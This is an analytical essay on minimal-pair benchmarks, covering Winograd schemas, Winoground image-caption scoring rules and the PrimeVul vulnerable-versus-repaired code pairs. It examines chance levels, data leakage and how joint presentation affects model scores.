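The last two rows have the same value, although one has both answers right and the other has both wrong. Which of the two training produces depends on the model's initial probabilities. Suppose BERT starts with a probability of 0.8 for "the man" in the "weak" sentence and 0.7 in the "heavy" one, so it answers "the man" for both. If training adjusts just these two probabilities, the second falls faster, and they end up near 1 and 0. If the starting probabilities had been swapped, the same training would have made both answers wrong. In this simple case, the method turns a judgement about which sentence suits "the man" better into two separate answers.

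In practice, the same model handles all the pairs, so a strong leaning on one pair can influence a weak leaning on another. This fits Klein and Nabi's explanation that the model combines weak signals.

The symmetry supports their claim that the gain reflects knowledge. The rule that twins have different answers doesn't indicate which answer belongs to which twin, so a model with no other information would still average 50%. Their trained model scored well above that on the Winograd sentences, at 69.6%. It also improved on tests without twins, where it couldn't have inverted a twin's answer. On one of these, a set of 60 pronoun questions taken from ordinary texts, it scored 90%, compared with 75% for the best earlier method without labels.

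The fifteen-point gain on the 60-question test amounts to only nine questions, and accuracy on that test fell by more than ten points when Klein and Nabi removed a secondary term that pushes the candidates' probabilities further apart. On the Winograd sentences, they claim a seven-point improvement over an earlier method's 62.6%, but their results table lists that method at 63.8%, which makes the improvement 5.8 points.

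The main objection is that the pairs are a form of supervision, because someone had to find the word that changes the answer. Klein and Nabi acknowledge that relying on expert-written twins is a strong assumption, but argue that the model gets no more information in training than it would at test time. This is true of the published collection, but a contestant in the challenge as designed would see only one sentence of each pair.

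Their experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from the rule, because they removed only the secondary term. Training on the same sentences in random pairs would have been a useful comparison. The most likely explanation is that BERT already had some relevant knowledge, and training on the rule helped it use that knowledge to answer. The 69.6% is a fair score for the trained model, but it overstates what BERT could do before that training. Applying this kind of loss directly to the language model can also make training unstable, as Klein and Nabi (2021) report in *Attention-based Contrastive Learning for Winograd Schemas*, where they apply it to the model's attention instead.

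### One twin in training and the other in the test

Testing twins in separate contexts doesn't isolate them if the model has already trained on one of them with its answer. This can lower or raise accuracy on the other twin. A model that has memorised "the man" as the answer for "weak" may wrongly give the same answer for "heavy". If it has learned from other pairs that near-identical sentences have opposite answers, it may instead invert the memorised answer and get it right. Training on one twin may also just teach the model something useful about lifting.

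The clearest case is WNLI, one of the language tests in *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). It turns Winograd sentences into questions about whether one sentence implies another. For example, "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset" implies "Jim was so upset", but "Jim comforted Kevin because he was so upset" does not. Wang and colleagues found that some training and development questions shared a second sentence but had opposite answers. A model that memorised the training answers would therefore get the matching development questions wrong, while a program that reversed the answer to the nearest training question could get them right without understanding either question. The official test set used new, unpublished sentences.

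WinoGrande probably has a similar leak. Crowd workers wrote its sentences in pairs, but Sakaguchi and colleagues filtered them one at a time. They trained 64 simple classifiers on random parts of the data and removed sentences that at least three-quarters of the classifiers answered correctly. This often removed one sentence of a pair and kept its twin. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the sentences in the later, smaller filtered release had no twin there. Elazar and colleagues found twins for only 568 of the 1,267 sentences in its development set.

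The missing twins may well be in the training data. According to Elazar and colleagues, the creators released the removed sentences as extra training material, for a total of 40,938 training sentences. Adding the development and test sets makes 43,972, only 13 fewer than Sakaguchi and colleagues had put through their filter, so very few of the removed sentences can have been left out. However, Kocijan and colleagues describe the large training set as consisting entirely of twins. If they mean that every sentence has its partner in that set, the partners of the development sentences can't be there. Matching sentences across the released files would show whether they are.

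Elazar and colleagues' results are consistent with a leak. Their model got 78.3% of the whole development set right, but only 71.5% of the sentences whose twins were also in the set. That implies about 84% for the sentences without twins. They suggest that these sentences are easier and may contain unintended clues. But the filter was supposed to remove easy sentences, and a model that had trained on the missing twins could show the same advantage, so we can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right.

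Some training sets contain test sentences. Kocijan and colleagues note a large overlap between the 273 Winograd sentences and the training and development sets of WNLI. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (Emami, Trischler and colleagues, 2020) reports that a version of RoBERTa trained on WNLI scored 91.2% on the 273 sentences, and the overlap casts doubt on that score. The training set that Klein and Nabi used, a collection of pronoun questions written by students, overlaps much less. Six of its examples closely match Winograd sentences, and six test sentences account for only 2.2 percentage points of the score.

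Copies of the test sentences without answers seem to matter less. Emami and colleagues searched the ordinary text that BERT and RoBERTa had trained on for passages resembling the test sentences. BERT got 79.2% of the Winograd sentences right when the search found something similar and 69.5% when it didn't. But the advantage disappeared for the closest matches, most of which were exact copies. A copy of "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy" doesn't show who "he" is, but a similar sentence can give the answer, as in "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy", where the pronoun points to Melissa.

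A search for exact copies won't find a sentence's twin, because the two differ by a word. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a dataset whose checks missed a similar kind of overlap. Its builders had kept whole families of examples out of training, and their checks found no texts or families shared between training and evaluation. But all 114,321 evaluation examples contained a phrase that also appeared in training, and that phrase determined the answer. The builders' software had recorded this overlap from the start, but nobody had read the field where it was stored.

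## Winoground: matching two captions to two images

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea of Winograd schemas to pictures. It contains 400 groups of two images and two captions. The captions in each group use the same words in a different order, so a program that ignores word order can't tell them apart. In one group, the captions are "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". Four experts wrote the captions and picked the photographs so that each caption suits one better than the other.

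A Winograd contest uses one sentence from each pair, but a Winoground score uses all four items of a group. The tester shows the model one image and one caption at a time and records its score for how well they match, giving four similarity scores per group. CLIP, an older model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, produces the score by multiplying the two lists. For a chatbot such as GPT-4.1, testers can ask whether the image shows what the caption describes and use the probability of a "yes" as the score. The model therefore scores each image and caption combination separately, and any comparison happens in the scoring rule.

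### Three scores from four numbers

Call the similarity of image 1 and caption 2 s12, and so on, where image 1 belongs with caption 1 and image 2 with caption 2. Thrush and colleagues calculate three scores:

- The text score counts a group as correct if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other one (s11 > s12 and s22 > s21).
- The image score counts it as correct if each caption scores higher with its own image (s11 > s21 and s22 > s12).
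- The group score requires all four of these comparisons to come out right.

With random similarities, a group has a one-in-four chance of passing the text score and the same chance of passing the image score. Its chance of passing both is one in six, not one in sixteen, because the two scores compare the same four similarities. A group passes both only if the two correct pairings have the two highest similarities. There are six ways to choose two of the four, and each pair is equally likely to be the top two.

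Every model in the original study fell below that level. The best, VinVL, had a group score of 14.5%. When both photographs came from the same photo series, most models got no groups right, which Thrush and colleagues took as a sign that these models always scored one image higher, whatever the caption.

Published scores need some care because papers use the score names differently. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, swap the definitions of the text score and the image score. *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023) describes the group score as the average of the other two, which would give VinVL 27.75% instead of 14.5%. Other papers, such as *BEiTScore* (2026), which is about judging image captions, still use the original definitions.

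All three scores rest on relative judgements. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) instead tests absolute judgement, using yes-or-no questions about one image and one caption at a time from 26 of the groups. The model mPLUG-Owl2 got 92% of the questions right when the answer was "yes" and 27% when it was "no". It therefore answered all four of a group's questions correctly in at most 27% of groups.

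### Choosing the better of two pairings

Zhu and colleagues replace the four comparisons with a single group matching score, which requires only that the correct pairings have the higher total similarity (s11 + s22 > s12 + s21). With k images and k captions there are k! one-to-one matchings, so the chance level is 1/k!. This is 1/2 for Winoground and 1/6 for groups of three images and three captions, compared with 1/60 for the strict group score on groups of three.

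Suppose a model produces these similarities:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Image 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Image 1 scores higher with caption 2 than with caption 1, so the group fails on the text score. It also fails on the image score, because caption 2 scores higher with image 1 than with image 2. But the matching is right, because the correct pairings add up to 1.55 and the wrong ones to 1.42. Swapping the captions would raise image 1's score by 0.02 but lower image 2's by 0.15, so the rule assigns caption 2 to image 2 and leaves caption 1 for image 1. A student who crosses off names in a matching exercise uses the same kind of elimination, but here it is done by the scoring rule rather than the model.

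Three quantities show what the rule ignores. Let D be the total for the correct pairings minus the total for the wrong ones. The caption lean is the absolute difference between the two captions' totals across both images, and the image lean is the absolute difference between the two images' totals across both captions. In the example, D is 0.13, the caption lean is 0.17 and the image lean is 0.27.

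| Score | A group is correct if | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Text | D is greater than the caption lean | 1/4 |
| Image | D is greater than the image lean | 1/4 |
| Group | D is greater than both leans | 1/6 |
| Group matching | D is greater than zero | 1/2 |

A model might give caption 2 a higher score with every image, perhaps because its wording is more common. Adding 0.10 to both of caption 2's similarities increases the caption lean but doesn't change D, because each total contains caption 2 exactly once. The matching score therefore can't be used to detect a default answer. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) derives the same cancellation for a method of training safety models, where adding a constant to every score for one label raises all the assignments the method compares by the same amount.

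These leans cause many of the failures under the strict rule. *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) describes a way to remove from the embeddings what the two items of a pair share. For one version of CLIP, this raised the group score from 9% to 31% and left the text score at 31%. This result follows from the conditions in the table if the procedure removes the image lean but not the caption lean. Every group that still failed had a wrong caption preference. The group score rose by 21 to 27 percentage points for all five models in the study.

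### The results, corrected for chance

Zhu and colleagues applied both rules to Winoground and to two other tests with groups of the same shape. MMVP-VLM covers visual details that models tend to miss, and ColorSwap covers which object has which colour. The table shows their results for SigLIP-B16, a fairly small model of the same type as CLIP, and for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. They chose GPT-4.1 because it was the most recent GPT model available to them that provided the probabilities they needed.

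Because the rules have different chance levels, the last two columns give each score rescaled as (score − chance) / (1 − chance), so 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect score.

| Test and model | Group score | Matching score | Group score, corrected | Matching score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | 67.00% | −8% | 34% |
| Winoground, GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 91.38% | 64% | 83% |
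| MMVP-VLM, SigLIP-B16 | 22.96% | 81.48% | 8% | 63% |
| MMVP-VLM, GPT-4.1 | 68.15% | 88.52% | 62% | 77% |
| ColorSwap, SigLIP-B16 | 30.33% | 88.00% | 16% | 76% |
| ColorSwap, GPT-4.1 | 91.08% | 97.42% | 89% | 95% |

The correction makes SigLIP's 67% on Winoground look much less impressive, since it is only a third of the way from chance to a perfect score, but some improvement remains. SigLIP's similarities did contain information about the correct pairing, but its leans were large enough to hide it under the strict rule, where SigLIP scored below chance. A model with strong leans can get a lower group score than random numbers would.

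Another of their figures helps to separate new correct answers from more lenient scoring. SigLIP scored 62% when Zhu and colleagues had it choose a caption for each Winoground image separately, without requiring the two choices to differ. This is almost certainly the share of images given the right caption, not the share of groups in which both images were. A version of CLIP scored 57.5% on the same measure, nearly twice the text score of the CLIP model that Thrush and colleagues tested.

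If so, the one-to-one rule raised the share of images with the right caption by only five percentage points, from 62% to 67%. Much of the rise from 10.25% came from dropping the comparisons between images and from collecting correct answers into complete groups, which plain inversion also does.

For illustration, suppose SigLIP's text score was 31%, close to CLIP's. An image accuracy of 62% would then mean that SigLIP gave both images the same caption in 62% of groups and gave both the wrong caption in 7%. To reach 67%, the matching rule would have to match 58% of the same-caption groups correctly, compared with 50% by chance. The similarities would therefore contain only a little information about these groups.

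### Training the model on its own matchings

Zhu and colleagues argue that a model can convert its matching score into an equally high group score. They call the procedure SimpleMatch:

1. Calculate the four similarities in each test group.
2. Choose the pairing with the higher total.
3. Train the model on the chosen pairings until it reproduces them.

After this training, the model gives high similarities to the chosen pairings and low ones to the rest, so it passes all four comparisons in every group where it chose correctly. The procedure never uses the correct answers. Zhu and colleagues skip this training for the results in the table because they reason that the score under the strict rule would always equal the matching score. GPT-4.1's 91.38% is therefore the ordinary model's matching score, not a retrained model's score under the strict rule.

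The conversion is valid, but it isn't evidence of ability. Zhu and colleagues calculate that it also raises a random guesser's expected group score from one in six to one in two. Training on random guesses would produce this gain without teaching the guesser anything about the images or captions.

Test-time matching goes further by repeating the cycle and starting with the groups where the model is most confident:

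1. Find the better pairing in each group and calculate its margin, which is the difference between the two totals.
2. Keep the groups whose margin is above a threshold, and treat their pairings as if they were correct.
3. Train the model on those groups.
4. Lower the threshold and repeat with the newly trained model.

On Winoground, the first round of training used about 21% of the groups. The threshold then fell to zero over ten rounds, until the training covered the whole test. This raised SigLIP's matching score from 67% to 72.5%. A fixed threshold gave 70.1%. A rising threshold gave no improvement because the model learned all its initial guesses, including the wrong ones, in the first round. The full method also raised SigLIP's score from 81.48% to 89.44% on MMVP-VLM and from 88% to 94.25% on ColorSwap.

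The scoring rule does not explain these gains, because it was the same before and after training. The method also worked on tests that show one image with several captions, where a model cannot rule out a caption by matching it to another image. In WhatsUp, one such test with four captions per image, CLIP's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 56.8% on one half and from 30.9% to 49.9% on the other.

A result from another version of WhatsUp is harder to interpret. On groups of two images and two captions that differ in "left" and "right", CLIP began with a group score of zero and a matching score of 40.78%, which is below chance. After test-time matching, it scored 95.87%. Most of CLIP's initial pairings were wrong, so its most confident ones must have been more accurate than the rest. Otherwise, the training could easily have taught it to reverse the two words.

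The choice of settings weakens the claim that the method needs no outside supervision. Zhu and colleagues recommend a first threshold that selects 15% to 30% of the groups, but they went outside this range when doing so improved performance, including on these WhatsUp groups. Knowing which threshold performs better requires the correct answers. The exact choice mattered little on Winoground, where three different starting thresholds all led to an improvement.

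The trained model also no longer answers each group independently. Danelski (2026) says in *Making AI smarter without more training data*, a university announcement of the method, that the method needs no new training data "beyond test questions". The 72.5% score therefore comes from a model trained on all the test questions, using the rule that each caption belongs to one image, so it doesn't predict how the model would do on a new image and caption presented alone.

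### Matching without knowing the groups

Both the strict rule and the matching rule use information about which pair of captions belongs with which pair of images. Zhu and colleagues also removed this information and treated each test as one large matching problem. On Winoground, they assigned 800 captions to 800 images, one each, to make the total similarity as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best assignment without trying them all.

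| Test | Groups known | Groups unknown | Groups known, after training | Groups unknown, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 67.00% | 44.38% | 72.50% | 46.78% |
| MMVP-VLM | 81.48% | 39.63% | 89.44% | 44.54% |
| ColorSwap | 88.00% | 88.00% | 94.25% | 92.00% |

Knowing the groups raises SigLIP-B16's score by 23 percentage points on Winoground and by 42 on MMVP-VLM, where the score more than doubles. On ColorSwap it adds nothing before training, probably because the model rarely confuses one group's objects with another's and makes nearly all its mistakes within groups.

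The task without groups is much harder, so 44% is a respectable result. Random assignment would give one image in 800 the right caption. A model that always found the right group but couldn't tell its two captions apart would get about 50%.

Diwan and colleagues had already found that models often fail to find the right group. They compared every Winoground image with every caption and ranked the captions for each image. With CLIP, the correct caption ranked first for 27% of images, in the top two for 48%, and in the top ten for 78%. For the 52% of images where the correct caption fell outside the top two, at least one caption from an unrelated group ranked above it.

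Zhu and colleagues point out that even without groups, matching scores 44.38%, far above the strict group score of 10.25%. This comparison is too favourable to matching, because 44.38% is a share of individual images, whereas the group score counts a group only when everything in it is right. The 44.38% can't be a share of two-image groups, since it equals 355 images out of 800, and 355 is an odd number.

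### Does the group score underestimate models?

Zhu and colleagues say that the strict group score systematically underestimates what models can do, because it imposes unnecessary constraints and can count a correct matching as wrong. They make the same claim in the abstract of the paper's first version, from October 2025. But in that version they also write that there is "nothing wrong" with using the group score, and they call the gap between the two rules an "arbitrage opportunity", meaning a chance to gain from the difference. Neither phrase appears in the ICLR 2026 version, which presents the matching score as a correction.

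They are right about one ability, because the strict score can miss information in a model's similarities about which of two pairings is better. In the worked example, the model's similarities reflect a real difference between the images, but they also tend to be high for image 1 and caption 2 whatever the pairing. The model therefore gets the same group score as one that matches both images to the wrong captions.

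The extra comparisons are unnecessary only if each caption is guaranteed to belong to exactly one of the two images. A person searching a photo library for "some grass in a mug" has no such guarantee. If a photo of a mug in some grass has high similarity to almost any caption about grass, it may come up first, because there is no second caption to match it with instead. This mistake comes from the image lean that the matching rule cancels. A program that checks captions one by one has the same problem, and it also needs a threshold, which none of the Winoground scores test.

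The matching score is therefore a good measure of relative judgement within a known group, but a poor replacement for the group score. It measures an easier task, and correcting for chance makes the two percentages more comparable but does not remove that difference. Publishing both would show how much of a model's failure comes from a general preference for one caption or image, and how much from being unable to tell which pairing is right.

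*Video-MME-v2* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of gap. It tests models on groups of related questions about videos and replaces average accuracy with a stricter score that gives less credit for isolated correct answers. It describes this score as the more faithful measure of ability, just as Zhu and colleagues describe their more lenient one. For one small model, LLaVA-Video-7B, the stricter score was only about 40% of its average accuracy. These questions aren't minimal pairs, and the score is meant to measure consistency, so a scoring rule that filled in one answer from another would defeat its purpose.

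There is a better argument for comparing items within some Winoground groups. Diwan and colleagues found groups where a caption describes both images correctly, or neither quite correctly, and only a comparison shows which image it suits better. They point out that someone with perfect judgement could score zero on such a group if asked about each image-caption pair separately. The matching rule is closer to what the experts intended for these groups. But Diwan and colleagues also identified 171 groups with neither this complication nor any of the other special difficulties they looked for, and separate questions about those groups should be fair.

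### Human performance and joint presentation

Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's 91.38% is the first Winoground result above the estimated human performance of 85.5%. The human figure comes from Thrush and colleagues, who hired people online, showed them one image and one caption at a time, and asked them to answer yes or no to whether the two matched. At least ten people judged each of the 1,600 combinations, and the share who said "yes" served as the similarity score. Under the strict rules, these similarity scores gave a text score of 89.5%, an image score of 88.5% and a group score of 85.5%.

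People and GPT-4.1 therefore both judged the items one combination at a time, but the comparison applies the strict rule to people and the more lenient matching rule to the model. Under the strict rule, GPT-4.1's 69.75% is well below the human score. Under the matching rule, the human score would be at least 85.5%, because every group that passes all four comparisons also has the higher total for the correct pairing, and it would almost certainly be higher.

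One of the groups that people failed shows why. In one image, a child looks at someone through a magnifying glass, and in the other, a child looks at someone while holding the glass down at one side. All ten participants accepted both images for the caption "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them", and the strict rule counts this tie as a failure. For the other caption, "the kid looks at them with the magnifying glass", more people accepted the correct image than the wrong one. The correct pairing therefore has the higher total similarity, so people would pass this group if the similarities were added up.

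Calculating a human matching score wouldn't require a new experiment, because the existing judgements cover all four combinations in every group. Until someone compares that score with GPT-4.1's 91.38%, the claim that the model surpassed people is unsupported. Correcting each existing figure for its own chance level removes the model's apparent lead, because both come to about 83%. Thrush and colleagues also combined the answers of at least ten people to get the human figure, and a typical person answering alone might do worse.

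Thrush and colleagues expected people to score substantially higher if they saw both images and both captions together, or if many more people judged each combination. Seeing everything together would let people notice what distinguishes the two images, choose the better caption even when both are acceptable, and use elimination. If the instructions require a one-to-one match, there are only two possible answers, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The result is then comparable with a matching score, not with the strict group score.

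The same would be true of a model that received all four items in one prompt. Zhu and colleagues didn't test GPT-4.1 this way, so their result doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 would compare the items itself. Many earlier models couldn't accept such a prompt. *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* used a two-step procedure for questions about two images because its models could process only one image at a time.

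Diwan and colleagues came closest to a joint test with older models. They noted that a person choosing between two images can compare them directly, while the models scored each image alone. To give the models a similar opportunity, they joined two older models' internal representations of two combinations, such as one caption with each of the two images. They trained a small network on 300 groups to pick the better combination and tested it on the other 100.

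The network did no appreciably better than guessing, or than networks trained on partly scrambled answers. Its best range over 11 runs was 53.5% to 59.5%, and the corresponding range with scrambled answers reached 54.8%. The experiment was small, and a different network might have found something this one missed. But the result suggests that showing both options together doesn't help when the representations of the individual combinations lack the necessary information.

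## PrimeVul: vulnerable code and its repaired version

Security fixes are a ready source of minimal pairs, because developers often change only a line or two to remove a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit). For example, a function (a named block of code that does one job) might copy a user's name into a space for 64 characters without checking its length. A longer name would overwrite whatever is next to that space in memory. The fix may be one added line that rejects names of more than 64 characters. Only the old function is vulnerable, but the two versions are nearly identical.

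Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, collected such pairs for PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions from open-source projects. They started from commits, the recorded sets of changes that developers make to a program, and labelled a function vulnerable before a security fix and benign after it. Earlier datasets labelled every function in the commit this way, which mislabelled harmless code that developers had tidied up at the same time. Ding and colleagues kept a function only if it was the only one the commit changed, or if the official description of the vulnerability pointed to it. Three of the researchers checked 50 functions selected by each rule and agreed with 86% of the "vulnerable" labels under the first rule and 92% under the second. For four older datasets with automatic labels, the figures ranged from 25% to 60%.

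PrimeVul has 5,480 pairs in which the two versions share at least 80% of their text. A model's answers to a pair have four possible outcomes:

- Both right: the model flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one.
- Both flagged: it calls both versions vulnerable.
- Both cleared: it calls both versions safe.
- Reversed: it clears the vulnerable version and flags the repaired one.

In 2024, Ding and colleagues gave GPT-4 the functions from the 564 test pairs one at a time and told it to reason step by step. It labelled both versions correctly in 12.94% of pairs, called both vulnerable in 54%, called both safe in 24% and swapped the labels in 8%. A simulated random guesser labelled both correctly in 22.70% of pairs, and Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was no better than guessing.

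That is a little harsh, for the same reason as with ALBERT on the Winograd sentences. The percentages correspond to 73 correct pairs and 47 reversed ones, and guessing would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time. GPT-4 could tell some of the versions apart, but it often flagged both, which hid most of that ability.

### Asking about one function at a time

In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) ran the separate test on newer models, putting each function in its own prompt, asking three times and taking the majority verdict. On 200 PrimeVul pairs, seven models had pair scores between 7% and 18%. They also used a pooled set of 1,000 pairs, 423 from PrimeVul and the rest from other collections of security fixes, and the full outcomes on that set show why the scores are so low.

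| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 |
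| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 2.6 |

The net score in the last column is the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs, in percentage points. Cichoń and Dmitruk use it to compare each model with a null model that flags every function with the same probability p, regardless of its code. The null model flags both versions in p² of pairs and clears both in (1 − p)². It gets p(1 − p) of pairs right and reverses the same share, so its net score is zero for any p.

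The net score distinguishes GPT-5.2 from a null model with the same flag rate, which the pair score alone does not. GPT-5.2 flagged about 88% of functions. A null model with that flag rate would get roughly 10% of pairs right, close to GPT-5.2's 11.1%, but it would also reverse 10% of pairs, whereas GPT-5.2 reversed only 1.9%. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, has a higher pair score than Claude Opus 4.8, but it reverses six times as many pairs, and its net score is lower.

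Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 smaller open models. For 37 of the 68 models, the uncertainty range of the net score included zero, so there was no clear evidence that they could tell a vulnerable function from its repair. Yet these models weren't answering at random, because nearly all of the 68 gave the same verdict to both versions more often than the null model would. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text common to the two versions determines the verdict. This is a fair account of the 37 models but too strong for the best ones. Grok 4.3 gave the two versions different verdicts in 29% of pairs, and both verdicts were correct in 87% of those.

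Their warning about scores for single functions applies to F1, which combines the share of vulnerable functions a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A program that flags every function gets an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models, 0.672, but one of the lower pair scores. The warning doesn't apply to plain accuracy when the test includes both versions of every pair. If every function also gets a verdict, accuracy equals (1 + net score)/2, with the net score as a fraction, so either score can be calculated from the other. The seven models' accuracy ranges from 51% to 61%.

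### Showing both functions at once

*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a broad test of models on programming tasks, put both versions of a function in the same prompt and asked the model to label each one. Of 200 PrimeVul pairs, GPT-4.1 labeled 90.8% correctly and GPT-5 labeled 80.3% correctly. GPT-3.5 labeled only 13.0% correctly and swapped the labels in 47.9%. Half of the 26 models scored above 50%.

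The two studies' scores measure different things but are easy to confuse, because both studies use the four outcomes that Ding and colleagues defined. In their survey of published results, which omits TREAT, Cichoń and Dmitruk give about 22% as the best pair score for any untuned model.

Subtracting one study's scores from the other's would still be a mistake, because the prompts and most of the models differ. Cichoń and Dmitruk used one prompt wording, while Gao and colleagues used three. Each study also drew its own 200 pairs, possibly from different versions of the dataset. The dataset's maintainers announced a revised release in September 2024 on the project's page, DLVulDet's *PrimeVul* (2024), and the paired test set that Cichoń and Dmitruk drew from had 435 pairs instead of the original 564.

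Some of these differences are probably too small to matter much. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that having another model read the verdicts changed the pair score by a median of 0.1 percentage points, although a few models' scores changed by more than ten. Cutting GPT-5.2's output limit to 1/32 of its original value changed its score by about two points. Moving one model between six datasets changed its score by 5 to 16 points. Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't vary the wording of the prompt, which could have a larger effect. Gao and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked anywhere from 3rd to 18th among the models, depending on the wording.

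Three models appear in both studies by name, so we can compare their results more closely. The table splits each pair score into how often the model gave the two versions different labels and how often those labels were correct. The results for versions shown separately come from the pooled set, and those for versions shown together come from TREAT's PrimeVul pairs.

| Model | Presentation | Both right | Different labels | Right way round, of those |
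|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Separate | 17% | 22% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Joint | 82% | 86% | 95% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Separate | 21% | 31% | 67% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Joint | 61% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Separate | 4% | 7% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Joint | 9% | 43% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Separate | 18% | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | Joint | 91% | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | Joint | 80% | 84% | 96% |

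Most of the gap comes from how often a model gives the two versions different labels. DeepSeek-R1's pair score is 64 points higher in the joint test. It would still have been 50 points higher if the model had given different labels as often as it did in that test but had them the right way round only 79% of the time. The comparison between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-4.1 is less controlled because the models differ, but how often the labels differed accounts for even more of that gap. GPT-4.1 gave different labels nearly five times as often, and when the labels differed, the two models had them the right way round about equally often.

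GPT-4.1 gave the two functions different labels in 97.8% of pairs. A null model does so in at most half of pairs, when it flags 50% of functions. GPT-4.1 therefore labeled the functions much as if exactly one in each pair had to be vulnerable.

### Could elimination produce these scores?

A model told that one function is vulnerable and the other isn't can use the elimination shortcut. TREAT makes it possible to estimate how well models would do with this shortcut, because Gao and colleagues also tested the same 26 models on 200 single functions, about half of them vulnerable. The predictions in the table come from applying the elimination formula in the first section to each model's accuracy on those functions.

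| Model | Single functions right | Pair score predicted from elimination | Pair score observed | Reversed, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.8% | 68% | 90.8% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.5% | 62% | 81.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 79% | 80.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.5% | 81% | 73.3% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 68% | 41.5% | 16.2% |

Twelve of the 26 models scored above the prediction, most of them by a wide margin. The prediction assumes that whether a model knows one answer in a pair is independent of whether it knows the other. Even without that assumption, elimination doesn't explain GPT-4.1's score. If GPT-4.1 never knew both answers in the same pair, which is the case where elimination helps most, its pair score would be only 70%.

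GPT-5's pair score matches the prediction, but it reversed fewer pairs than elimination would. Elimination always labels one function vulnerable and the other not vulnerable, so a pair score of 79% would leave 21% of pairs reversed. GPT-5 reversed 3.7%. It could have avoided reversals by using elimination only when it could classify at least one of the functions, and otherwise giving both the same label, but then it would have got only 57% of pairs right.

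DeepSeek-R1 gives the same result without any assumption about its underlying ability. It reversed 4.7% of pairs when the functions were shown separately and 4.2% when they were shown together, although it gave the two functions different labels almost four times as often when they were together. If it had produced the extra differing labels by guessing one function's label and giving the other the opposite, about half of the extra pairs would have been reversed.

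The single functions aren't an ideal baseline, because they don't come in pairs. PrimeVul contains 228,800 benign functions, and very few of them are repaired versions of vulnerable ones. A function that never had a flaw is probably easier to recognize as benign than one that differs from a vulnerable function by a line. The models would probably do worse on the paired functions if tested on them separately, which would lower the predictions further. Cichoń and Dmitruk's separate test supports this. All its functions came from pairs, and none of their seven leading models got more than 61% of them right.

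In Gao and colleagues' results, 20 of the 26 models labelled functions more accurately in the paired test than in the single-function test. For those models, the results contradict the paper's description of the paired test as harder and its scores as generally low. GPT-4.1 labelled about 92% of the functions correctly when it saw both versions, compared with 60% when it saw one function at a time. Inversion can't explain this gain either, since it adds no correct answers.

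### What a model can see in both versions

If elimination doesn't fully explain the stronger models' improvement, comparing the functions must also have helped. The simplest possibility is that a comparison needs no threshold, so a model that rates both versions as suspicious can still pick out the more suspicious one.

The formula for forced choice gives a rough idea of how much this would help. In the separate test, DeepSeek-R1 flagged 85% of the vulnerable functions and 72% of the repaired ones, a d′ of about 0.45. How often it gave both versions the same verdict implies a correlation of about 0.64 between the evidence for one and the evidence for the other. With these two values, the formula predicts that the model would choose correctly 70% of the time if it compared the same evidence side by side. In TREAT, DeepSeek-R1 reached 89%, counting each pair with equal labels as half right.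 The estimate is crude, since the pairs differ and the evidence may not follow a normal distribution, but it suggests that DeepSeek-R1 found more evidence when it saw both versions together.

Length is one such piece of evidence. The repaired function is longer in 87.5% of the 1,000 pooled pairs, because fixes usually add code. A program that always labels the shorter function vulnerable would get 87.5% of these pairs right. (Cichoń and Dmitruk also report 91% for this rule, but that doesn't match their count of the pairs.) Only GPT-4.1 scored higher than 87.5% in TREAT. A model that is given one function at a time can't use this rule, because it can't compare the two lengths.

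TREAT's 200 pairs may not have the same proportions as the pooled set, but the rule must work fairly well on PrimeVul. The vulnerable version is longer in 125 of the pooled pairs. Even if all 125 came from PrimeVul, the rule would be right for 70% of the 423 PrimeVul pairs in the set.

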